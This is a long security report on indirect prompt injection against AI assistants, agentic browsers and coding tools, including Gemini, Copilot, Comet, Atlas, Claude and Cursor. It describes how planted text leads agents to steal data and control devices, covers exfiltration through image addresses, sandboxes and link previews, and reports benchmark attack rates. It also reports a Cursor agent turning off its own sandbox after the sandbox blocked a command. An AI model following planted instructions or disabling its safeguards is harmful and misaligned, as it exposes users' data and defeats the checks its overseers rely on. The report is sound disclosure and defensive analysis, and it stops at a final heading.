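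Gemini had a protection that should have limited the damage. A main model plans the work and calls on specialised agents, such as one for the calendar and one for Google Home, which controls household devices. Only the main model may start an agent, and each agent's working text stays within that agent. But the calendar agent has to report the user's events to the main model, and its report included the invitation's title, which contained the planted instructions. They called for an action after the user replied with a word such as "thanks". When the reply came, the main model still had the title in its conversation and started the Google Home agent. The attack worked within the rule about who may start an agent because it had taken over the main model.

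In this way the researchers opened a connected window in an apartment, switched on the boiler and turned on the lights. On Android phones they could also make Gemini open other apps. One invitation caused it to open Zoom, which streamed video of the user to the attacker's meeting. Two invitations used together caused the phone's browser to send the titles of six meetings to an outside server.

The paper sorts 14 scenarios into five classes and rates the risk of each, first without countermeasures and then with those the researchers propose.

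| Threat class | Scenario | Risk without countermeasures | Estimated risk with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning (affects one conversation) | Abusive speech | High | Low |
| | Spam | Medium | Very low |
| | Phishing | Very high | Medium |
| Long-term memory poisoning (affects later conversations) | Disinformation | Low | Very low |
| Tool misuse (abuses the agent that read the item) | Deleting or adding events | Medium | Very low |
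| Automatic agent invocation (starts a different agent) | Opening windows | Critical | Medium |
| | Switching on the boiler | High | Low |
| | Switching lights | High | Low |
| Automatic app invocation (starts another app on the phone) | Downloading a file | Medium | Very low |
| | Locating the user | High | Low |
| | Streaming video of the user | Critical | Medium |
| | Stealing meeting details | Very high | Medium |
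| | Stealing email | Critical | Medium |
| | Self-spreading worm | Critical | Medium |

The researchers did not carry out all 14 to the same degree. They describe phishing and the worm as extensions of attacks they had run, and for disinformation they rely on an earlier blog post.

The researchers adapted their rating method from ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for cars. Each scenario gets an impact level, from negligible to critical, based on the worst of its financial, operational, safety and privacy effects. Its likelihood score is the average of six marks from 0 to 3, where a higher mark means an easier attack. By the paper's description, most of the attacks get 3 for equipment (a laptop), 2 for expertise (a computer science graduate), 3 for opportunity (any time), 2 for knowledge (the victim's email address), 3 for preparation (under a day) and 2 for user interaction (something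 the user does often). The average is 2.5, and any score of 2.4 or higher counts as "very likely". A matrix then combines likelihood and impact into a risk rating.

Nassi and colleagues state that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk, but their list has 10 such threats out of 14, which is 71%. The higher figure would fit 11 out of 15, perhaps because they ran the Zoom attack through both an invitation and an email and counted it twice. The difference hardly matters, and the matrix would still rate the same ten threats high or worse if the attacks were rated "likely" instead of "very likely". These ratings are judgements about how easy the attacks are to mount, not measured success rates.

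The estimates for the protected system are more fragile. The researchers assume that an attacker would now need a cluster of processors, advanced knowledge of AI, details of the defences and several months. The marks become 1, 1, 3, 0, 0 and 2, which average 1.17, just under the limit of 1.2 for "unlikely". If any mark were one point higher, the average would be 1.33 and all six medium risks would become high. The paper's claim that countermeasures can reduce the risk to between very low and medium therefore depends on a guess about attackers' effort that puts the average only just under the limit.

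The user had to ask about their calendar or mail and, for most of the more serious attacks, send a short reply. The researchers call this a "1/2-click" attack because people do these things several times a day. Its interaction level is ordinary use. The attack also depends on a Google calendar setting that lets users accept invitations from everyone, from known senders only, or only after they respond to the email. The stricter settings would keep out a stranger's invitation, but one from a colleague or former partner who is already a known sender could still get through.

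The researchers told Google in February 2025 and gave it 90 days. Google's statement, which the paper reproduces, calls the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed them working on live products. Google said it had added more confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses and classifiers to detect prompt injection, and had deployed these to all users before the findings came out. Its evidence that these defences work came from its own internal testing. In 2026 the security firm SafeBreach, where Yair works, got past Google's newer defences through phone notifications, according to AI Fire's *hackers found a new way to trick gemini through whatsapp*.

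### The same route in other products

Google had a similar problem in Gemini Enterprise, its assistant for companies. Noma Security found the flaw, called GeminiJack, in June 2025 and reported it the same day, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*. An outsider could plant instructions in a shared document, an invitation or an email. TechRepublic's *GeminiJack Zero-Click Flaw Exposed Millions of Users in Google Workspace AI* explains that whenever an employee ran a search, the assistant gathered the relevant items and treated everything in them as safe to interpret. The attacker could then steal mail, calendar entries and documents.

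Press accounts differ on what the employee had to do. SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data* says the attack required no user interaction, but SC Media's *Google addresses 'GeminiJack' exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise* says a routine search triggered it. The second account is more precise, and it means GeminiJack required the same level of user interaction as EchoLeak. TechRepublic also wrote that "millions of users were affected". That can only refer to people whose product had the flaw, since the other reports describe what attackers could have done. Google has patched the flaw.

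AgentFlayer is Zenity's name for the set of demonstrations it presented in August 2025, including the attacks on Salesforce Einstein and Cursor. In the attack on ChatGPT, the attacker hid an instruction in tiny white text in a document and shared it with a victim who had already connected Google Drive to ChatGPT. As The Decoder reports, the victim only had to ask for something like a summary of a recent meeting. ChatGPT then searched the Drive for API keys, the passwords that programs use with one another, and sent them to an outside server. Unlike EchoLeak, which could take data already in the model's context, this attack made ChatGPT search for the data the attacker wanted.

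The attacker needed only the victim's email address, according to *Pwn the Enterprise*, Zenity's own notes on the demonstrations. OpenAI paid a bounty of $1,111. The notes list the problem as fixed, with the explanation "injection we used no longer works", which does not rule out an attack with different wording.

For the Einstein attack, Zenity used a form on the company's public website to request more information, instead of sending an email. The company's software turned the answers into customer records, which Einstein later read. Companies use such forms to receive sales enquiries from strangers, and would lose those enquiries if they closed this route.

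### Instructions that a text filter cannot read

EchoLeak's email got past a filter because it looked ordinary. An attacker can also encode the instructions so that the filter can't read them. Many assistants can write and run small programs, including ones that decode text. A filter that inspects a page before the model sees it finds only meaningless characters, and the instructions become readable only when the assistant's own program decodes them.

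Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026) describes an attack of this kind on Grok, xAI's assistant. The user asked Grok to summarise a web page that the attacker had prepared. Grok decoded the page's hidden instructions and followed them, sending the user's name, approximate location, subscription level and all their messages in that conversation to an outside server without warning the user or asking for confirmation. Adversa calls the attack zero-click, and asking for a summary is ordinary use, but the user had to point Grok at the attacker's page, which EchoLeak did not require. The attacker would therefore first have to get people interested in the page. An assistant that works inside a web browser and chooses its own pages would reduce that difficulty.

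Adversa AI reported the flaw to xAI on 3 June 2026. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no date for a fix, and did not answer two further messages in August. The attack still worked on 19 August. Adversa published its account the next day, without the material needed to repeat the attack.

Salt Labs, another security research group, found a comparable weakness in Manus, an AI agent that can connect to Gmail. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports that the researchers first sent an email with a plainly worded hidden instruction. Manus warned its owner, but the researchers noticed that it had begun to carry out the instruction before a safety check interrupted it. They tried several ways of encoding the instruction until they found an unusual one that the check did not recognise in time. Manus decoded the text, ran it as a program on its server, and warned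 the owner afterwards.

The test ran a harmless program and stole no data, but it showed that the sender of an email could run code of their choice inside the agent's system. TechRadar does not say exactly what the owner had asked Manus to do. In its general example of such an attack, the user asks for a summary of an email, which would again be ordinary use. Salt Labs reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme, and the attack no longer works.

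Emails and web pages contain encoded text for many legitimate reasons, so blocking all of it would also block legitimate content. Adversa AI recommends reviewing an encoded passage that comes with decoding instructions rather than blocking it automatically. It also found that an encoded attack can fail because the model may refuse to run the decoding program. A related attack on Gemini, in which the user typed the encoded text directly, worked much less often in August than in June. Adversa could not tell whether Google had changed the filters, the model or both.

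## What changes when the assistant works inside a web browser?

An agentic browser is a web browser with an AI assistant that can operate it. Perplexity's Comet is one, and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas was another until OpenAI retired it in August 2026 and moved browsing into the ChatGPT desktop app. Google and Microsoft have added assistants to Chrome and Edge, and Anthropic offers Claude as a Chrome extension. The user sets a task, such as booking a plumber, and the model works through it one action at a time, seeing the updated page after each one.

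Attackers can put text in front of a browser assistant more easily than a mailbox assistant, because many websites display text that strangers wrote, such as reviews, comments, posts and profiles. The user is also usually logged in to several sites, and the browser attaches the stored logins to a request whether the user or the assistant made it. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a test in which the security firm sent a user a malicious direct message on Instagram. When the user asked the assistant to summarise the latest message, the assistant followed the instructions in it and collected contact names or pieces of other conversations for the attacker. Trail of Bits did not name the products it tested, because their makers declined to coordinate disclosure.

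The agent also does the clicking, but websites often ask for confirmation before a risky step on the assumption that a person will read the question. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) describes how text planted in a page can make a browser agent authorise access that wasn't part of the user's task.

### Why the separation between sites fails

Browsers enforce a same-origin policy, which prevents a script on a page from one origin from reading a page from another. An origin is the combination of a web address's scheme (such as https), host name and port number. The policy lets a user safely keep her bank open in one tab and a dubious recipe site in the next. It doesn't restrict what the user herself chooses to do, so she can still copy her balance from the bank's page and paste it into a form on the recipe site.

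The browser gives the agent much the same access it gives Maria. The agent can read and type into both pages, but unlike Maria, it may follow instructions from the recipe site.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) built a working attack on Atlas, described in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*. The attacker's page contains a frame, which displays a page from another site. The same-origin policy stops the attacker's scripts from reading the frame's contents, but the agent can read them. When the user asks the agent to summarise the attacker's page, it also reads planted instructions to include the frame's contents and enter the summary into a form. The form then automatically sends the summary to the attacker.

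Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven browsers in January and February 2026. Like Atlas, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet gave their agents the access this attack needs, but the researchers did not complete the attack in those three. Brave, Edge and Firefox let their agents do less and kept sites better separated. The researchers conclude that, in the more permissive browsers, the same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

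The attack works only if the sensitive site allows other sites to frame it and the browser sends the user's login to the framed page, so a well-configured bank would be a poor target. A malicious advertisement in a frame can also steal from the page around it. OpenAI declined the report because it lacked a complete prompt injection attack. That reason now looks weak, because two security firms have since demonstrated injections against Atlas.

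An agent can carry data from one site to another even when no attacker is involved. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, point out that an agent keeps a history of what it has read, so payment details from one page are still available to it on the next. In one of their examples, a user asks the agent to write a summary of a page into a text box on that page, and the agent includes private material from a frame belonging to another site. They built a benchmark of such situations, with and without planted instructions, and tested five browsers and six models. Unauthorised transfers occurred consistently, even though the browsers still enforced the ordinary same-origin policy on scripts.

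Some proposals would extend the policy to agents. Trail of Bits suggests a rule under which an agent that has read pages from one site may send requests only to that site, and an agent that has read pages from several sites may send none. This rule would have stopped the attack on Atlas, but it would also stop an agent from copying a delivery address from an email into a shop's order form, which is the kind of chore people want agents to do.

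Wang and colleagues chose a milder rule. Their software labels each piece of data with the site it came from, carries the label over to the model's output, and asks the user for approval before the data enters a different site. It removed every violation in their benchmark and made the browser 2% to 6% slower. However, they do not count a transfer the user approves as a violation, so the result shows that the software detected the transfers, but not how often a hurried user would approve a bad one.

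The failures found so far in agentic browsers have three causes. A page may contain instructions that the agent follows, an ordinary web flaw may let an outsider send messages to the assistant as the user, or the maker may have removed a browser rule while building a browser into another program. Each needs a different fix, and a model that better resists malicious instructions helps mainly with the first.

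### Pages that instruct the agent

In March 2026 Zenity disclosed PleaseFix, a group of attacks that trick an AI agent rather than a person. The name refers to ClickFix, a scam in which a page shows a fake error and persuades a person to paste in a command that supposedly repairs it.

Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes an attack on Comet that began with a calendar invitation. The invitation appeared to be for an ordinary job interview, but the researchers had added text resembling a button below a long blank space in the description. When the user asked Comet to accept the meeting, the agent read the whole description and followed the fake button to the attacker's website, which redirected it to an address on the user's disk. Comet searched the folders, opened a file containing credentials and sent the contents to the attacker in a URL. In one version Comet displayed a warning after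 sending the data, and in another it displayed none.

Any browser will show a local file to a person who types in the file's address. Comet's agent had inherited this ability, and only the model's judgement determined when to use it. Zenity Labs calls the technique "intent collision", because the agent merges the user's request and the attacker's into a single plan. The term describes the event well, though the technique does not seem to differ from indirect prompt injection in general. Zenity also calls the attack zero-click, in the looser sense that includes attacks triggered by ordinary use.

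Perplexity responded well but needed more than one attempt. It stopped relying on the model and changed the browser's code to block the agent from local file addresses. Zenity Labs got past the first version of the block within four days by writing the address differently, and confirmed a second version on 13 February 2026. Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* later reported another bypass, which Zenity has disclosed to Perplexity. As with the link filter in EchoLeak, a check on how an address is written has to cover every possible form. Running the agent in a process that has no permission to open the user's files would be safer.

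A second attack on Comet used the password manager 1Password. If the victim had left the 1Password browser extension unlocked, the hijacked agent could steal stored passwords or take over the whole account, according to Zenity (2026). 1Password attributed the problem to Comet's design. The Decoder reported that both companies had issued fixes, but users had to switch some of them on, so anyone who kept the default settings remained exposed.

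At the Black Hat security conference in August, Zenity extended the findings to Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Atlas and Edge. In its most damaging example, a user asked Claude to summarise an inbox that contained one malicious email. Claude then sent out the victim's Gmail, shared their Google Drive and took over several accounts. Zenity says this worked even in the mode where Claude asks before acting. On Comet, Gemini and Edge, the researchers reached developer tools running on the victim's machine, which a website should not be able to control.

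According to CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers*, some of the companies issued fixes and others replied that the behaviour was intended. Zenity's co-founder, Bargury (2026), partly agrees with the second group, calling the agents' access "design choices, not vulnerabilities" in *PleaseFix*. The dispute is therefore about whether the design is acceptable, and buyers should not expect a patch for behaviour the maker considers intended.

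Demonstrations by Zenity, which sells protection for AI agents, don't show how often such attacks succeed. Zenity refined the Comet invitation against its own test account until it worked reliably across a range of requests. This method is realistic, since a real attacker could do the same and send the victim only the finished version, but it shows only the best case for the attacker.

*Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) describes LayerX's BioShocking attack from June 2026, in which a malicious page drew the agent into a puzzle game where the usual rules did not apply. The next step of the game sent the agent to the victim's private code repository, where the victim was logged in, and had it copy out login credentials. LayerX used a harmless file in place of real secrets, and the attack worked on all six products it tested (Atlas, Comet, the Claude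 extension, Fellou, Genspark and Sigma).

LayerX says the attack works because an agent drops its safety limits once it treats its surroundings as fiction. This is plausible, but Mascellino's account mentions no comparison with a page containing the same request without a game, so the fiction may have contributed less than the attack's name suggests. The redirect also mattered, because the browser let the agent follow a link from an untrusted page into an account where the user was logged in, without asking the user first. LayerX recommends requiring the user's confirmation for this step. OpenAI fixed the problem in Atlas, Perplexity closed the report without acting, and the three smaller companies did not answer. Anthropic attempted a fix, but LayerX says it failed.

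An attacker can also target the user through the agent's answer. In ChatGPhish, an attack from May 2026, the user asks for a summary of a page, and text planted in the page puts a phishing link into the assistant's reply. This works even if the assistant can only read and write. The user still has to click the link and fall for whatever it opens, but the link appears to be the assistant's recommendation. Trail of Bits showed how far planted text can control an answer by getting an agent to state that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon. The assistant's maker could remove all outside links from summaries, but that would make a web assistant much less useful. Showing each link's real destination and marking the link as coming from the page would preserve more of that usefulness.

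### Outsiders who reach the assistant's input

ShadowPrompt exploited a flaw in ordinary web code that let any website send a prompt to the Claude extension, which handled it as the user's own request. The attack did not depend on the model mistaking a page's text for an instruction.

*ShadowPrompt*, by Koi, the security firm that found the flaw, traces it to two mistakes. The extension accepted prompts from web pages so that Anthropic could run an introductory demonstration for new users. It accepted them not only from claude.ai but from every subdomain, meaning any site whose address ends in .claude.ai. One subdomain hosted software from Arkose Labs that checks whether a visitor is human, and an old version that was still online would run code supplied by any page that embedded it.

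The attacker's page therefore loaded the old component in an invisible frame and gave it a script that sent the extension a prompt. The extension accepted the prompt because it came from a claude.ai address. The victim only had to visit the page, so this was a one-click attack if a link brought them there. Koi writes that an attacker could have read the victim's Google Drive, sent email in their name or stolen a token giving lasting access to Gmail. The extension had more than three million users.

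Koi reported the flaw on 26 December 2025. On 15 January Anthropic restricted the extension to the exact address of its main site, and on 19 February Arkose Labs removed the faulty component, which also protected people who had not updated the extension. Either change alone would have stopped the attack. Anthropic's change is more fundamental, because a company cannot easily guarantee that every page on its subdomains is free of such flaws, especially when some pages run another firm's code.

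Varonis' *Deep Dive into Architectural Vulnerabilities in Agentic LLM Browsers* (2026) examined Comet, Atlas, Edge's Copilot and Brave's Leo. According to VPNCentral's summary, *Agentic AI browsers open a new path for prompt injection*, Comet let certain approved sites send commands to a powerful built-in extension, so a scripting flaw on one of those sites could have let an attacker read a local file. The CometJacking attack reached the assistant's input more simply, through a link.

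As with a prompt from a link, training the model to distrust web pages would not have stopped ShadowPrompt. Web developers have known about the kinds of flaws behind it for decades, and a conventional security review can find them. These flaws exposed every site where the victim was logged in, whereas similar flaws in an ordinary website usually expose only that site's data.

### Coding tools that loosened their built-in browsers

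Several programming assistants now include a small browser so the AI can preview the website a developer is building. In October 2026 the security firm Forever published attacks on five of them under the name EMBRACE. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* explains that a normal browser follows three rules: a page cannot run commands on the computer, a local file cannot read the user's other files, and only the browser controls what the address bar shows. Each maker had loosened its browser's restrictions to suit the assistant, and in each product one of these rules no longer applied.

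| Product | Rule that failed | Status on 29 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | A page cannot run commands | Fixed on 1 October |
| GitHub Copilot | Only the browser writes the address bar | Fixed on 13 October |
| Claude Desktop | A local file cannot read other files | Apparently fixed |
| OpenAI Codex | A local file cannot read other files | Not fixed |
| Microsoft VS Code | A local file cannot read other files | Not fixed |

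Help Net Security lists only Codex and VS Code as still unfixed, which implies that Anthropic has fixed Claude Desktop, but it doesn't describe the fix.

In Cursor, a page displayed a harmless-looking button with a command for the agent hidden behind it. The agent read the command and asked the developer for permission to run it, which the developer granted with one press of Enter. Cursor's sandbox, a restricted area meant to contain such commands, blocked the first attempt. The agent then turned the sandbox off and tried again, though the page contained no instruction to do so. The approval step in AgentForger had the same weakness, since the agent could turn that off too. The Cursor attack did not work every time, and results varied by model.

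GitHub Copilot's fault was simpler. A page could supply its own address to the program, which checked only that it looked like a web address. Forever's page displayed a fake sign-in form under GitHub's real address. The agent's list of open tabs also gave GitHub's address for the page, so a user who asked the agent which site they were on would probably have got the wrong answer.

The attack on the other three products began with a malicious project a developer had downloaded. The assistant offered a link to a file in the project, and one click could expose files elsewhere on the disk, including the keys developers use to log in to servers and cloud services.

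Anthropic and Microsoft declined Forever's reports about this, citing Workspace Trust, a prompt that asks developers whether they trust a project's folder. The argument has some force, because a trusted project can often run its own code and so hardly needs a browser flaw to read files. But Gal Weizman of Forever says that everybody agrees to the prompt because an AI coding tool is unusable on an untrusted project. Agreeing to let an assistant work on a project also doesn't clearly mean accepting that opening a report from it may expose the rest of the disk. Anthropic was inconsistent, since it declined the report that Forever filed on 23 July but accepted one that Noma Security filed a day later. OpenAI had not answered Forever's report of 27 July.

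### How often web agents click on planted buttons

The demonstrations above show what can happen once an agent follows a planted instruction. Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, measured how often agents start to follow one. They wrote 18 everyday tasks, such as looking up the details of a calendar event, for working copies of Amazon, Gmail, Google Calendar, LinkedIn, DoorDash and Upwork. They then planted text where an outsider could plausibly have written it. Each text combined one of seven principles of human persuasion, such as authority or scarcity, with one of five known methods of manipulating language models. That gave 35 texts for each task, or 630 trials for each model.

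An attack counted as successful if the agent clicked the planted button or link, which led to a site the attacker controlled. This criterion makes scoring unambiguous, but the test did not measure what the agent would have done on that site, so it doesn't show whether a theft would have followed.

| Model | Released in 2025 | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
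| GPT-5 | August | 89% | 13% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | April | 22% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February | 83% | 20% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | August | 61% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June | 61% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | May | 67% | 43% |

The average was 25%. LLaMA's low figure probably doesn't reflect caution, since a model that completes only 22% of its tasks may often get stuck before it clicks anything.

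All six models are now more than a year old, so these rates are not reliable estimates for current products. A later release date doesn't guarantee better resistance either. GPT-OSS-120B followed twice as many attacks as GPT-5, though OpenAI released it only two days earlier. Developers publish attack rates for newer browser agents, but they use their own tasks and attacks, so comparing their figures with these would not measure progress. The attacks on Comet, Atlas and Claude in 2026 show that later products could still fail.

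Buttons worked much better than hyperlinks, accounting for 735 of the 948 successful attacks, or about 78%. Some of that gap could come from the tasks, since the use of buttons or hyperlinks varied between them. Korgul and colleagues therefore ran a fairer comparison on the Gmail copy, giving three models the same task and the same 35 texts, both as buttons and as hyperlinks.

| Model | Clicked the button | Clicked the hyperlink |
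|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66% | 9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 46% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 46% | 6% |

With everything else equal, the button was seven to eight times as effective. The experiment does not establish why, but one likely reason is that the agents read each page as a structured list of elements, in which a button appears as one of the site's controls. An agent may therefore treat pressing the button as part of its task, but treat a link in someone's text as an invitation to go elsewhere. The same confusion would have helped the false button in Zenity's calendar invitation. If this explanation is right, a browser could help by labeling which elements the site's owner created and which came from other users, though it often cannot distinguish them unless the site marks them.

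Small changes in wording also made attacks succeed more often. When the researchers mentioned the user's actual task in the planted text, for example by offering access to "the meeting details" instead of "the content", successes rose from 7 to 39 out of 210 on a calendar task and from 14 to 35 on a food-delivery task. The paper calls these two tasks the most vulnerable, but their original success rates of 3% and 7% were far below the benchmark's average, so the experiment mainly shows that tailoring can improve attacks that usually failed.

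An attacker doesn't need to know which model the victim uses. Of the 80 attacks that worked on GPT-5, 74% to 90% also worked on each of the other five models. Attacks that worked on DeepSeek-R1 worked on the others only 39% of the time on average, so an attacker would do best to develop the attack against the most resistant model available.

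## How does data leave when the assistant is not allowed to send it?

Some assistants must ask the user before sending an email, and others can't send email at all. Data can still leave through a web address. Planted text can make the model write data into the address of a picture or page on an attacker's server. A request for that address delivers all of it to the server, including the data, whether or not the picture or page exists.

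A short address can often carry all the data an attacker needs. A login code, for example, has only a few digits. Many file services can also create a link that lets anyone who has it download a document, so the attacker needs only that link to get the whole document.

Which safeguard applies depends on which piece of software makes the request.

| Who makes the request | What triggers it | What limits where it can go |
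|---|---|---|
| The user's browser or app | Displaying an answer or message that includes an outside image, font or similar resource | The content security policy, if the page has one |
| The assistant's page-fetching tool | The model opens an address | Checks built into the tool |
| A messaging app that previews links | Someone, or an agent, posts a link | The app's preview settings |
| A background service that inspects files | The assistant saves a file containing an address | The service's own rules |
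| A code sandbox | The assistant runs a program | The sandbox's network restrictions |

A content security policy covers only the first row. A maker could write a perfect one and still leave the other four exits open.

### ReLeak: three ways out of one assistant

On 3 December 2026, Cato AI Labs (formerly Aim Labs, which found EchoLeak) published three attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot under the name ReLeak. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) calls all three zero-click. The victim didn't have to open the attacker's email, click a link or approve anything. But Copilot still had to process the email as part of a normal request, so the interaction level is ordinary use, as it was for EchoLeak.

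The researchers used AI agents to write and test hostile prompts, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Copilot rejected an email that gave it a direct command, but obeyed when the email presented the same demand as a routine business requirement needed to finish the user's task. TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026) quotes Cato's explanation that Copilot then treated the retrieved text as having authority over its actions. Microsoft's protection against prompt injection did not stop the reworded email.

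Once Copilot was following the instructions in the email, it could collect anything the victim had permission to read. The researchers found three ways to get that data out.

In the first route, Copilot put confidential text into an image address in its answer. The browser contacted Bing, and Bing's server passed the text on by requesting the attacker's address. TechRadar mentions Teams instead, but Infosecurity Magazine and Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* name Bing. SearchLeak also sent data out through Bing. Microsoft said on 4 June that it had fully mitigated SearchLeak, but Bing could still carry data out of Copilot when Cato reported the ReLeak flaws between 29 July and 20 August.

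In the second method, Copilot created a document containing an address with the stolen data in it and saved the document to the company's OneDrive or SharePoint storage. A Microsoft service that processes stored files then visited the address. The researchers got this to work with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. The browser's policy didn't apply because the service made the request, and Punto Informatico reports that it could do so even after the chat had ended.

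The third was Copilot's code interpreter, which writes and runs small programs, for example to analyse a spreadsheet. These programs run in a sandbox, which Microsoft's documentation said blocked outgoing traffic. The researchers found a way to send data directly from the sandbox to an outside server. According to TechRadar, the restriction depended on settings that a program inside the sandbox could change. Such a restriction has to be enforced outside the sandbox, where those programs can't change it.

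| Exit | What contacted the attacker's server | Catalogue number | Fixed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code interpreter | A program in the sandbox | CVE-2026-78501 | 17 September |
| Generated file | Microsoft's file-processing service | CVE-2026-124132 | 11 November |
| Image in the answer | Bing's server | CVE-2026-124115 | 15 November |

Each exit worked on its own, and Cato did not demonstrate all three in a single attack. After Microsoft closed the sandbox exit in September, an attacker with a working email could have used either of the other two for nearly two more months. The separate dates suggest that Microsoft closed the exits one by one without fixing the weakness they shared, which was that Copilot followed instructions in the email. Cato knew of no affected customers.

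Reddy and Gujral describe EchoLeak getting past a content security policy through a Teams service that the policy allowed, so TechRadar is wrong to say that Microsoft introduced such a policy after EchoLeak. The larger change since 2025 was that Copilot could do more. Cato argues that as Copilot gains more ways to act, attackers can use the old weakness to get data out in more ways, and the file and sandbox routes fit that description well.

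Cato also says that "too little progress has been made". Cato sells protection for AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in saying this, but the evidence mostly supports it. Copilot's refusal of the direct command is not clear progress, because EchoLeak's email had already avoided direct commands. Microsoft perhaps responded a little faster to ReLeak, fixing each flaw within three and a half months, compared with about four months to fix EchoLeak fully.

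### A browser loads more than images

Microsoft had already had a problem of the kind described in the table's first row. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, describes a Copilot feature, introduced in autumn 2025, that displayed small web pages inside the chat. Microsoft's software removed image tags from these pages, evidently to prevent leaks, but Rehberger found that it still allowed fonts and style-sheet background images, which a page can also load from outside. He also found that the content security policy was especially permissive about fonts, so a font request could carry the text of an email to an outside server.

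Copilot showed the page's code by default, so the user still had to switch to the preview before the browser would load anything. Rehberger added to the planted text a request that Copilot open the preview itself, and it did. The attack then needed only ordinary use of Copilot, with no extra click. In the demonstration, the victim opened a shared Word document and typed a greeting to Copilot, which then searched the mailbox for a particular email and leaked it. The attack worked in the desktop and online versions of Word and in Excel.

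Copilot appears in many Microsoft products, each with its own content security policy for the page. Rehberger found that these policies varied widely, and that some allowed long lists of sites, including test systems and, apparently, domains that individual employees had added. A team that builds an assistant for other people's pages doesn't write those pages' policies, so it can't rely on them. Blocking every outside request from the preview would have been safer than listing the forbidden kinds, as the gap in the link filter in the EchoLeak case had already shown.

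Rehberger reported the problem on 16 October 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it on 5 March 2026. It is listed in the public catalogue of software flaws as CVE-2026-24299.

### Messages that make requests

Copilot Cowork is a Microsoft agent that carries out office tasks with its user's permissions. According to Microsoft's documentation, it asks before sending an email or posting in Teams. In May 2026, PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* reported that Cowork could still message its own user without approval, and that the user had no setting to change this. These messages can leak data because they can include outside images, which the user's mail or chat program requests when the user opens the message. The planted instructions made Cowork put download links for the user's files into those requests.

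The malicious instructions took up only five of the 81 lines in a skill, a file that teaches the agent how to do a task. People often find skills online and upload them, which takes more action than receiving a stranger's email. The attack succeeded in all five trials, but an attack that works 55% of the time would do the same about once in 20 sets of five. PromptArmor also found that Cowork leaked more documents with Claude Opus 4.7 than with the automatic setting, which switched between that model and a less advanced one. Opus 4.7 leaked more because it searched more thoroughly for the user's recent work.

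PromptArmor presented this as a design risk rather than a specific bug. Administrators can block downloads of sensitive files, but staff could then no longer print them or open them in the ordinary Office programs. Willison (2026) wrote in *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that preventing this kind of leak remains the biggest challenge in designing agents.

Link previews can leak data without the user opening the message. When someone posts a link in an app such as Slack or Telegram, the app usually fetches the page to show its title and a thumbnail. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* points out that this is the same type of request a click would make. Suppose Maria talks to an agent through Telegram, and planted text makes the agent reply with a link whose address contains her data. Telegram fetches the preview when the reply arrives, so the attacker can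 have the data before Maria reads the reply.

PromptArmor reported this leak through link previews in February 2026. It found that OpenClaw, an agent that people often use through messaging apps, was exposed on Telegram unless the user changed the default settings. TechNadu's *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews* also lists Slack, Discord and Microsoft Teams with Copilot Studio. Embrace The Red's *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* had already described the danger in 2024, using Slack as the example, and explained how developers could avoid it.

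The problem may have persisted because no single company is clearly responsible. The messaging company has to offer a setting that turns link previews off, and the agent's developer has to use it. PromptArmor would like messaging apps to offer the setting for individual chats. Maria would then lose previews only in her chat with the agent, which seems a very minor inconvenience.

### The fetching tool that stayed on

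Atlassian lets an organisation switch off web search for Rovo, its assistant. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, published in August 2026, reports that this did not cut Rovo off from the open web, because a separate tool that opens pages stayed on. Instructions hidden in a file that the user uploaded could make Rovo use this tool to leak Jira tickets and Confluence documents, with no approval step. A user who came back to the chat later would see the help they had asked for and no trace of the theft.

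PromptArmor traces the flaw to a missing check on whether the agent had composed the address itself. The check matters because the agent can put private data it has read into an address it composes, but not into one the user typed before the agent read that data.

The Hacker News disputes PromptArmor's claim that the attack is zero-click, because the victim had to give Rovo the hostile file and then make a request. The objection is fair for the demonstration, but PromptArmor says that other material Rovo reads, such as support tickets, could also contain the attacker's instructions. If so, some victims would only need to use Rovo normally.

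Atlassian thanked PromptArmor for its report in May and gave it a case number, but PromptArmor says it heard nothing more despite sending two reminders. Atlassian fixed RovoBlast, the one-click attack on Rovo, on 8 July. PromptArmor still described Rovo as vulnerable on 5 August, and The Hacker News could not confirm any later fix. No one had independently reproduced the finding about the web-search setting either. Until Atlassian clarifies this, an administrator can limit which apps and groups use Rovo and which outside services it connects to.

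### How often a planted instruction gets data out

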